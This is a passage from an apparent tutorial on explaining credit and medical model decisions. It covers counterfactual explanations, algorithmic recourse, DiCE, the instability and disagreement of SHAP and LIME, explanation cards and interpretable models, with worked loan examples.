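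The eight-row loan table shows how λ affects which change is chosen. The target is the cut-off of 70, and each changed feature adds 1 to the distance. Leaving the application alone gives a loss of 676λ, because its score of 44 is 26 points short and the gap is squared. Lowering card use gives 16λ + 1, because the score would be 74. Raising income gives 400λ + 1. When λ is 0.001, changing nothing has the lowest loss (0.68, against 1.02 for lowering card use). When λ is 0.01, lowering card use has the lowest loss (1.16, against 6.76 for changing nothing).

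Real applications contain incomes, balances and dates, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000. The median is £30,000. The incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £10,000. The search divides each change by the feature's MAD, so a £5,000 raise counts as 0.5. If the MAD of card use is 20 percentage points, a 10-point cut also counts as 0.5, and the search treats the two changes as equally large. The researchers preferred the MAD to the standard deviation because one very high income affects it less. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce answers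 that change only a few features.

They tested three distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to differ for a student to get an average prediction. The answers for one student were as follows.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's real data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
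| Squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers are true of the model. The first includes an impossible grade average because grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, even a large change in grades counts as a small one.

For the two black students in the sample, the final counterfactuals also changed their race to white. No student can act on that change, but it is evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the features on which the decision depends.

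### Several valid answers, and one the applicant can use

The refused applicant in the loan example has more than one route to approval.

| Change to the application | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower card use | 74 | Approval |
| No missed payment | 74 | Approval |
| Higher income | 50 | Refusal |
| Lower card use and higher income | 80 | Approval |

Changing card use alone or the missed payment alone gives a valid counterfactual at distance 1, so both score equally on the objective. The two features also have equal SHAP values. Both counterfactuals are sparse, meaning they change few features. Changing card use and income together is also valid, but less sparse.

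Lower card use gives the applicant recourse because she can pay down her card. The clean payment record is only a counterfactual, since she can't go back and make the payment she missed. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call a feature immutable if a person can't change it at all, such as age, and conditionally immutable if it can change in only some cases, such as a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. Even a changeable feature may be a poor basis for advice. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, contrast asking for a smaller loan, which an applicant can do today, with repairing a long-standing bad credit rating.

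Counterfactuals should also be plausible, meaning that the changed application could belong to a real person. A suggestion to get a higher degree and become younger fails this test, even if each new value is common by itself.

Some counterfactuals are worth keeping even though the applicant can't act on them. If the lender's records are wrong and she never missed a payment, "without the missed payment, we would have approved you" shows her that correcting the record would reverse the refusal.

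### What the main methods add

Warren and colleagues counted over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals by 2022. The core definition has hardly changed since. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still defines a counterfactual as a minimal change that alters the prediction, preferably in few features. Methods differ mostly in how many counterfactuals they return and which changes they allow.

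**Several answers at once.** A single counterfactual may happen to be the one an applicant can't use. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore developed DiCE, which looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purposes as before, but are averaged over the k answers. The third rewards variety. K is a table whose entry for answers i and j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. With two answers, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1 and about 0.94 if D is 3. The reward is therefore close to 0 for very similar answers and levels off once they are clearly different.

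DiCE also replaces the squared error, which in the loan calculation would penalize an application scoring 90 more than one scoring 74, although the lender would approve both. DiCE's loss falls to zero once the model gives the desired result a probability of about 73%, so it doesn't penalize overshooting. After the search, DiCE returns slightly changed features to their original values wherever the result stays the same, so the explanations change fewer features. Users can also lock features or set limits, such as a maximum income.

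Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, one of them consisting of real loans. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten, while methods without the variety term returned more duplicates and failures. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original case, and variety does not guarantee usefulness. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman whom the model predicted to earn $50,000 or less, one counterfactual was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. She could do little with that answer, though a developer could learn a good deal about the model from it.

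DiCE's original search follows gradients, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly, which a decision tree's does not. Trees can be searched more directly. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) start at the leaf where a refused application ended up, go through the leaves that lead to approval and list the conditions that differ. They then discard answers that would lower the applicant's income or credit score. CFNOW, a tool described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), finds any input that gets the other result and then refines it.

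**Proving whether a usable counterfactual exists.** A search may find no usable counterfactual because none exists or because the search was poor. Ustun and colleagues showed how to distinguish these cases for linear models. From a list of feasible changes for a person with features x, they look for the easiest action a such that the model approves x + a. An integer-programming solver, a standard tool for problems with whole-number choices, either finds that action or proves that no listed action works. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

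The loan model is nonlinear, but its table is small enough to check by hand. The missed payment stays on the applicant's record, so her best possible score is 80. If the lender raised the cut-off to 85, she would have no recourse, however much she earned or repaid. At a cut-off of 75, she would have to change both her income and her card use.

With this tool, a lender can audit a model before using it. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that controls how many features a model keeps. The setting barely affected accuracy, but it did affect recourse. The median refused person with recourse had to move some feature by at least 20 percentiles in one model and 39 in another, where some people had no recourse at all. Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted,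 and suggested recording recent defaults instead. In another experiment, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median shift that young adults needed from 14 percentiles to 66. These audits show that recourse depends heavily on how the lender builds its model, so rewording the explanation can't provide it.

**Present and absent features.** A doctor may diagnose flu because a patient has a cough and a fever but not the chills that would suggest pneumonia. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) describes a method for explaining predictions in this way. The method finds pertinent positives, a smallest set of present features that is enough for the result, and pertinent negatives, a smallest set of absent features that would change the result if added.

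In the loan table, the pertinent positives are the missed payment and the high card use. Together they lead to refusal at either income level, but neither does so alone. The explanation omits income, although income has a SHAP value of −6. Low card use is a pertinent negative, which is equivalent to the counterfactual. The method is easiest to apply when "absent" has an obvious meaning, as it does for symptoms. For income, a developer must choose a value that counts as absent, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference.

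A semi-factual, or "even if" statement, describes a change that would *not* have altered the result: "Even if you had earned as much as the reference applicant, we would still have refused you." The loan model would give 50 in that case, so the statement is true. A program finds a semi-factual by searching for a large change that leaves the decision the same. Semi-factuals can save applicants from wasted effort, but they can also make a refusal look inevitable. In this example, the applicant would not learn that paying down her card would be enough.

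Most methods return exact values, which few people can hit. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that instead return a lower and an upper bound for each feature, such as "card use anywhere below 40%". A range gives the applicant some room for error and shows more of the model's behaviour, though point and interval counterfactuals did not differ significantly in the paper's experiment.

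### From a changed number to an action

A counterfactual gives the model's output for a different input, with everything else held constant. Counterfactuals are often thought to tell people what to do, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what else has to be true before an applicant can treat them as advice.

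People perform actions, and features change as a result. An applicant who needs a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job resets it, and the lender may refuse again even though the applicant reached the suggested income. Waiting for a raise increases both income and length of employment, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggested might be enough.

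The loan example has the same problem in reverse. In the model, higher income would not help as long as card use stays high, but someone who earns more may well pay off the card. Both features would then change, the score would rise to 80 and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant who took the semi-factual as advice would not try to raise their income, even though that plan would have worked.

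Causal recourse tries to account for such side effects. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proposed recommending interventions, or actions a person takes, and working out their consequences before running the model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines the task as finding the least demanding set of interventions whose full consequences lead to a favourable result. This requires equations for how the features affect one another. Suppose the percentage of their card limit that a person uses is typically 110 minus twice their income in thousands of pounds, and the applicant earns £25,000 and uses 80% of her limit.

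1. The equation gives 60% for her income, so her own circumstances add 20 points. The method assumes that these stay the same.
2. It sets her income to £45,000, for which the equation gives 20%.
3. It adds her 20 points back, which makes 40%, and runs the loan model with the new income and the new card use.

If the lender counts anything below 50% as low, the result is 80 and not 50.

The main weakness is that lenders rarely know the equations. *Causal Machine Learning* describes later work that only puts bounds on an action's expected effect, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) uses a probabilistic approach to recommend actions that are likely to succeed. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models, arguing that they are difficult to build and to explain to lay people. They also argued that a person checking records for errors doesn't need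 a causal model, since a wrong entry in one field usually has no effect on the others. This is a good argument for using counterfactuals to check data, but it doesn't apply to using them to give advice.

Counterfactuals are harder to act on in medicine than in credit. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a model of diabetes risk would give a woman a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. Patients can't set their insulin level directly, and a drug that altered it might change other inputs as well. Even if the score fell, the model alone could not show whether the patient's real risk had fallen too.

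### Distance, effort and the rest of a person's life

The search for the nearest counterfactual measures distance on a scale derived from other people's data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose scale makes $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose scale makes $10,000 equivalent to a year. The two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes are for her. Ustun and colleagues propose a formula that does rate improvement as harder near the top, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as more than six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. But the formula is the same for everybody, and people differ in which changes they would rather make. In a small pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, one participant would sooner have switched to a government job than asked for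 a smaller loan.

One remedy is to ask applicants what they can change, or to collect enough information to guess. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because to respect a person's freedom to choose, the lender would have to intrude on her privacy by learning about her health, family and plans. The lender would still miss some relevant facts. For example, an applicant about to take a job with better health insurance should not turn it down because an explanation recommended staying longer with her present employer.

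Omissions can also cause trouble. If the explanation mentions only income and debt, the applicant may change jobs without knowing that length of employment counts. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of features that must not change, or recommending a slightly bigger change than necessary as a buffer. A more troubling omission arises because counterfactual methods favour features that are easy to change. The applicant may then think the result was under her control when it largely depended on something immutable, even race.

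Advice also assumes that moving towards the suggested value helps. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long overshoots. They doubt that a real credit model would ever favour a lower income. But Ustun and colleagues computed lists of suggested changes from a German credit dataset, and one man's first option includes dropping his co-applicant, even though a second person to repay normally makes a loan safer. Lenders can prevent this by building the model so that such factors can only affect the prediction in one direction.

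Finally, "approved" may be the wrong foil. A cautious borrower who only wants a cheap loan learns little from a counterfactual that leads to an expensive one, and may not realise that a better rate was possible. The lender chooses which rate to explain, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the most profitable. They recommend that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, and that researchers track what people do after a refusal. Showing many counterfactuals, or letting applicants try out changes, would also help, but somebody with enough answers could reconstruct the model, so lenders have a reason to resist.

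### When the model changes first

Changing a feature takes time, and lenders retrain their models to keep up with the economy and borrowers' behaviour. Lowering her card use would put the refused applicant only 4 points above the cut-off. If she spends a year paying down the card and a retrained model gives her a score of 69, the lender will refuse her again, even though the original explanation was correct. DiCE and the method of Ustun and colleagues both assume that the model stays the same.

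Barocas and colleagues report a legal remedy, proposed by Wachter and colleagues, that would treat the counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the recommended change would get the loan, whatever the lender's model predicts by then. This moves the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which is better able to bear it. But the lender might have to make loans it expects to lose money on, perhaps during a recession. An expiry date would limit that risk and still let the applicant plan.

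The technical remedy is to look for recourse that would still work if the model changed. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, replaces the single current model with a set of slightly altered versions and searches for a change that works even in the worst of them. If the loan lender expected retraining to move scores by up to 5 points, the applicant would need 75 today. Lowering card use would no longer be enough, so the advice would be to raise income as well, for a score of 80. Applicants therefore have to do more, even if their lender never changes its model. The advice could also still fail if the model changed by more than the designers allowed for.

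Other work deals with changes in the applicant. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) builds robustness into DiCE's search. Günther and colleagues also wrote explanation cards for counterfactuals. They imagine a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to increase her account balance by $10,000. Saving takes her two years, so she reapplies at 34, but the counterfactual was computed for her earlier age. She is relying on it to hold when other features change slightly and when she saves more than the stated amount. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that holds only at a single point may give no reliable information about the model's behaviour.

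Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, contains advice for an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount also works as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. An applicant can plan much better with these conditions than with the counterfactual alone, but they describe the current model and might not hold if it is retrained.

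Some recourse fails after retraining because it never made the applicant more likely to repay. She could lower her card use by moving the debt to a loan that the lender's model doesn't count. Her score would rise to 74, but she would owe as much as before. If many applicants did this, low card use would stop predicting repayment, and a retrained model would give it less weight. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore proposes recommending only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. To do that, a lender has to know what causes people to repay, which a model trained only to predict repayment doesn't show.

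## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An applicant can't tell from reading an attribution or a counterfactual whether it is true of the lender's model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives an example. A 34-year-old who earns $92,000 asks to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and a credit model puts the chance of default at 94%. The researchers gave the attributions to a small language model, which wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans increased the risk. According to the attributions, all three reduced it. The text also left out the size of the loan, which contributed almost three times as much as any other feature.

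In that case the sentences were wrong even though the numbers were sound, but the numbers can also be wrong or depend on arbitrary choices. An explanation can also be true but uninformative. The lender in the eight-row example could truthfully tell every applicant it refuses, "We refused your application because it scored below 70," but that doesn't explain how the model arrives at a score.

### Tests of faithfulness can disagree

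Researchers use different tests to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

In one lending example, late payments raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and high card use raise them by 4, but only when both are present. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally between those two, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of the applicant's card use were wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

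Two of the tests give conflicting results for this notice. An explanation does better on comprehensiveness if removing its listed features changes the score more, and better on sufficiency if those features alone reproduce more of the score.

| Reasons listed | Fall in log-odds when the lender corrects both | Log-odds that remain when only these two are present |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
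| Late payments and card use | 7 | 3 |

The notice that includes card use scores better on comprehensiveness, and the other scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a test to suit the purpose of the explanation and justifying the choice, rather than simply ranking reasons by the effect of correcting them. If either of two problems triggers a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so such a ranking would leave out both. But a lender who wants applicants to find errors in their records has a good reason to look at the effect of corrections.

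### Different methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named a problem that people in the field already knew about, which is that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it making refusal less likely.

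LIME is the most common alternative to SHAP. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME describes how the score changes for cases similar to the applicant's, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the features.

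SHAP and LIME can both be right and still seem to conflict. In the earlier model, the score falls as income rises from £30,000 to £35,000, then climbs. SHAP gives an income of £30,000 a negative value, while LIME, if fitted only to nearby incomes, shows that a higher income lowers the score.

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement in six ways. Four consider only the top few features and count how many the two explanations share, and how many of those also match in rank, in sign or in both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features. Suppose SHAP ranks card use, missed payment and income highest, and LIME ranks missed payment, card use and length of employment highest. The explanations share two of their top three features, but neither has the same rank in both.

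The researchers compared six methods and found that the methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven, perhaps because a longer list can be ordered in more ways. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

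Newer results on credit data are similar. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME and SHAP shared only six top features on German credit data. Pratama and Tseng used 32,581 loan applications and averaged SHAP attributions over 100 applicants and LIME attributions over 50. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The different samples may explain some of this gap. A refusal notice lists only a few reasons, so agreement on the top ten doesn't help much if the top three differ.

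Pratama and Tseng also found that income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. They treat this as a sign of instability, but it may not be. Even in a model where more income always lowers the predicted risk, income will count against applicants who earn less than the reference and in favor of those who earn more.

More seriously, past defaults ranked 16th of 17 features in their data, even though defaults help determine the loan grade, which ranked second. A notice based on this ranking could describe the model accurately without mentioning the defaults that affected the grade.

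### The same method can give different reasons

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same SHAP program several times on the same model and people. In one run, the top three reasons for a credit refusal were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

The program had drawn different background people each time. In the eight-row loan model, this can change the order of the reasons. With all 100 training applicants as background, interventional SHAP gives the missed payment −18 and card use −13.5. Suppose the program instead draws ten of them at random and gets seven with neither problem, one with only a missed payment and two with both. The values become −14 and −17, and card use becomes the main reason.

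Hwang and colleagues used 100 background people, a common choice. With a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs had different leading features in 43% of comparisons. On smaller German credit and diabetes datasets, the usual leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs. The SHAP values changed very little between runs, but several features had nearly equal values, so small changes reordered them. Explanations of very confident predictions could be unstable too.

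Condensing the background data into a few typical cases made the runs agree much better, but the resulting top three features often differed from those computed from all the training data. Fixing the random seed similarly makes the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. TreeSHAP avoids some of the randomness, though the interventional version still depends on the people the lender picks as background data.

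The way a lender stores its data can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict income, froze it, and then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten groups before the model received them. With three equally wide groups, the model treated everyone under about 41 as 29. At most 5.8% of predictions changed category. But depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted category while their SHAP values for age changed by more than they normally would from rerunning the program. The order of the features barely changed. This is the reverse of what Hwang and colleagues found, so a stability check has to cover both the sizes of the values and their order.

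Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which SHAP explanations changed with a network's random starting weights or the order of its training examples. It also cites evidence that explanations become more stable with more training data.

In hospitals, the prediction may be unstable. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), repeated training gave the same patients different predicted risks, and the differences were larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. Decisions changed most often near the treatment threshold. If the cut-off for a statin is 10%, a patient whose predicted risk is 9% after one training run and 11% after another is above the cut-off only in the second. An explanation of why the patient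 is above it partly reflects chance variation between training runs.

### Explanations that hide a feature's role

A provider can also exploit this flexibility to make a biased model look harmless. Patel cites Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that this works against both LIME and SHAP. It relies on the trick already described for impossible inputs, in which the model handles real people differently from the artificial cases that both methods use.

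A provider may be able to hide a feature's role without changing the model. Patel cites an earlier finding that regrouping a feature such as age can change its SHAP importance, which a provider could use to make a discriminatory model appear neutral. Choosing a convenient reference can have the same effect. Either choice may have an innocent justification, so it is hard to prove that a provider meant to mislead. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can also manipulate counterfactuals, by training a model to have unstable ones.

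An applicant who sees a single explanation has almost no chance of noticing any of this. An auditor who sees only explanations has little more chance, and Günther and colleagues cite a result that checking explanations after the fact is hard. Auditors therefore need access to the model so that they can test its predictions for real people.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns about a model from an explanation, beyond the prediction itself. Their definition has three steps.

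1. Start with all the models the lender might be using.
2. Keep those that would give the applicant the same score. Call this set F_predict.
3. Of these, keep those that would also lead to the same explanation. Call this set F_explain.

The explanation is informative if Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict), where Rad is Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can match randomly assigned labels. If the models left after the third step can match random labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model treats people in general.

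Suppose a lender says it would have approved an applicant if her card use had been 35%. This rules out every model that refuses her at exactly 35%. But a very flexible model could approve her at 35% and refuse her at 34% and 36%, so the explanation is not informative. It becomes informative if the lender adds that any card use below 40% would be enough, as long as her other features stay within stated ranges, because this rules out every model that refuses anyone in that region.

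Limiting the model can also make its explanations informative. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are informative if the model's score can change only at a limited rate, and that SHAP values are informative for decision trees with few levels.

For SHAP values, a provider can instead state how much each value varies among similar people. The values add up to the score's distance from the average, so if none varies much, neither can the score. The 2026 paper on explanation cards proves that SHAP values are informative if these variations add up to less than the predicted probability, or less than one minus it. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 44% chance of repayment, and each of three SHAP values varies by at most 10 percentage points among similar people. The total is 30, which is less than 44, so the explanation is informative. But similar people's scores could lie anywhere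 between 14% and 74%, on either side of a 70% cut-off. Being informative in this sense is a weak requirement, and an explanation that meets it may still be of little use to an applicant.

### What an explanation card contains

An explanation card gives the recipient this extra information and instructions for interpreting the explanation. The provider has to work out which conclusions are safe to draw and write them down, so the applicant or doctor doesn't have to guess.

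The counterfactual card for a refused applicant has four parts: the decision and the suggested change, the range within which that change still works, other features that might stop it from working, and a description of similar applicants who would get the same decision and advice. In the German savings-account example, the similar applicants are under 26.5 years old and have no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The provider can read the range from a decision tree, because the conditions leading to the approving leaf define it. A forest of several hundred trees has no single such leaf, so producing the card would take more work.

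The sample SHAP card is for a doctor using a heart disease model. Suppose the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may infer that other patients around 43 have similar values, that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that risk generally rises with age. All three inferences can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but making the patient older lowers the prediction. This can happen because changing a patient's age may also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

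To make the card, the provider finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values against their ages. It then varies each patient's age, runs the model again and draws two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show this.

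The card can show that a SHAP plot is misleading but can't correct it. Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is fairly technical, and they leave user tests to future work, so we don't yet know whether doctors or applicants would understand either card. They also suggest cards could help providers meet the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

SHAP plots are completely reliable in this sense only for additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. But a person can look at those curves directly, without SHAP.

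### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use models that people can read, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, anyone who wants to use a black box must first prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. This rule would probably eliminate most black boxes from such decisions.

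The best-known trial of this idea in lending is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, run by the credit-scoring company FICO in 2018. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), FICO released data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict from 23 features who would fall at least 90 days behind on repayments within two years, and explain their models. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that FICO judged the entries by showing data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asking them to guess what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of an entry's score and their speed for 30%.

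One readable entry consisted of only two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) objects that such a model is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk, which a lender must do to set interest rates or move its cut-off. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The paper's own additive model, also readable, has an AUC of about 0.80. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which introduced that model, says that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

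The challenge is good evidence that readable models can compete on one credit dataset. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the judges were data scientists, not applicants. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) adds that an algorithm could do well at the prediction task without giving good explanations.

Other credit data show a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05). Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a larger gap when they tested their models on 6,517 applications.

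| Model | AUC | Good applicants refused (of 5,095) | Defaulters approved (of 1,422) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 570 | 473 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 44 | 370 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.954 | 40 | 364 |

Replacing logistic regression with a random forest would prevent more than 500 good applicants from being refused, which is a strong argument against insisting on the simplest model. The ensemble would make almost the same decisions as the forest, and the lender could no longer use TreeSHAP.

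Logistic regression is only one readable model, and it can't represent interactions without added terms. Hybrid models keep a logistic regression and add effects taken from small decision trees. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns a curve for each feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it performs about as well as leading black boxes on benchmarks that include income prediction and card fraud, though these tasks differ from lending. The evidence suggests that the performance lost by using a readable model depends heavily on the data and on which readable model the lender tries.

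A readable model can still confuse people. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. Someone still has to explain the result to applicants or patients, as with QCancer's fifteen coefficients, and the lender may want to keep its formula secret.

### Checks to run before anyone sees an explanation

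A lender or hospital can run the following checks on past cases.

1. Train several readable models on the same data as the black box and compare their errors. If the difference is negligible, use a readable one.
2. Run the explanation program on a model whose answers are known. For the eight-row loan model, with the applicant who scores 90 as the reference, SHAP should return −20, −20 and −6. This catches reversed signs, the wrong scale and the wrong reference.
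3. Explain each case at least five times with different background samples, and compare both the values and the top reasons. One run took Hwang and colleagues about ten seconds per person on their largest credit dataset. If the top reasons keep changing, use a larger background sample or exact values.
4. Retrain the model several times and count how often decisions and reasons change. A person should review cases whose decision depends on the training run.
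5. Correct each feature in turn, including those the explanation omits, and run the model again. This would have revealed the importance of card use in Shanklin and colleagues' example. For a counterfactual, confirm that the model approves the changed application, then try a slightly larger change and an applicant who is a year or two older.
6. Have someone independent of the model's developers choose the reference and other settings before seeing any results. That person should also compare the model's decisions for real people who differ in sex, ethnicity or age with the importance that the explanations give these features.
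7. Compare the final text with the attributions. Pratama and Tseng suggest three automatic checks: the text mentions only features from the list supplied, gives each the right direction and includes the most important one. Their language model's account of the $92,000 loan failed all three. When a text fails, they recommend sending a fixed template filled in with the correct reasons.

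## Turning the numbers into charts, sentences and conversations

The refused applicant in the eight-row loan table has two explanations, both true of the model. Compared with the reference applicant, who scores 90, her SHAP values are −20 for the missed payment, −20 for high card use and −6 for low income. Her counterfactual is that with low card use she would have scored 74 and got the loan. Someone still has to present both in a form she can read, and every format leaves something out.

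### Bars, waterfalls and force charts

The simplest chart gives each feature a bar that points left if the feature lowered the score and right if it raised it. The applicant would see two long bars of equal length and a short one, so the direction and relative size of each effect are easy to see. The chart leaves out the starting score, the final score and the cut-off unless the designer adds them. It also can't show that the missed payment and the high card use each lowered the score more because of the other.

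A bar's length means little without the scale. If the software stretches the longest bar to fill the space, someone with values of −2, −2 and −0.6 gets the same picture as this applicant. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants found the SHAP charts very confusing and complained that the inconsistent scaling had fooled them. People may also focus on the positive contributions and neglect the negative ones, as participants did in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Identifying critical design elements for increasing trust in computers* (Blandin, 2021).

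A waterfall chart adds a starting point. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that the first bar starts at the average prediction, each later bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last one ends at the person's prediction. The usual SHAP version puts the smallest bar at the bottom and works upwards. Here is the loan example, starting from the reference applicant's 90.

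| Bar, from the bottom up | Length | Running total on the chart | Model's score with these features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 90 | 90 |
| Low income | −6 | 84 | 84 |
| High card use | −20 | 64 | 74 |
| Missed payment | −20 | 44 | 44 |

The running totals look like scores, but the model never returns 64, because each bar averages over all orders. The chart therefore makes it even easier to think that fixing one of the two problems would add only 20 points.

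A force chart lays the same bars end to end in one row. *AcME* (2021) describes a layout with the features that raised the prediction on the left and those that lowered it on the right. The two groups meet at the prediction, with the largest contributions closest to it. SHAP's standard colours are red for raising and blue for lowering, and Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* that participants found this counterintuitive. Red marks features that helped an applicant if the model predicts her chance of repaying, but features that hurt her if it predicts her chance of defaulting.

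The same researchers asked people which parts of the displays had helped them most in understanding the model. Colour was the most popular answer, with 186 mentions, while only 16 people mentioned the base value, the chart's starting point. Dropping the base value because so few people mentioned it would leave readers unable to tell what the −20 is measured from.

### Reasons in words, and tables with two columns

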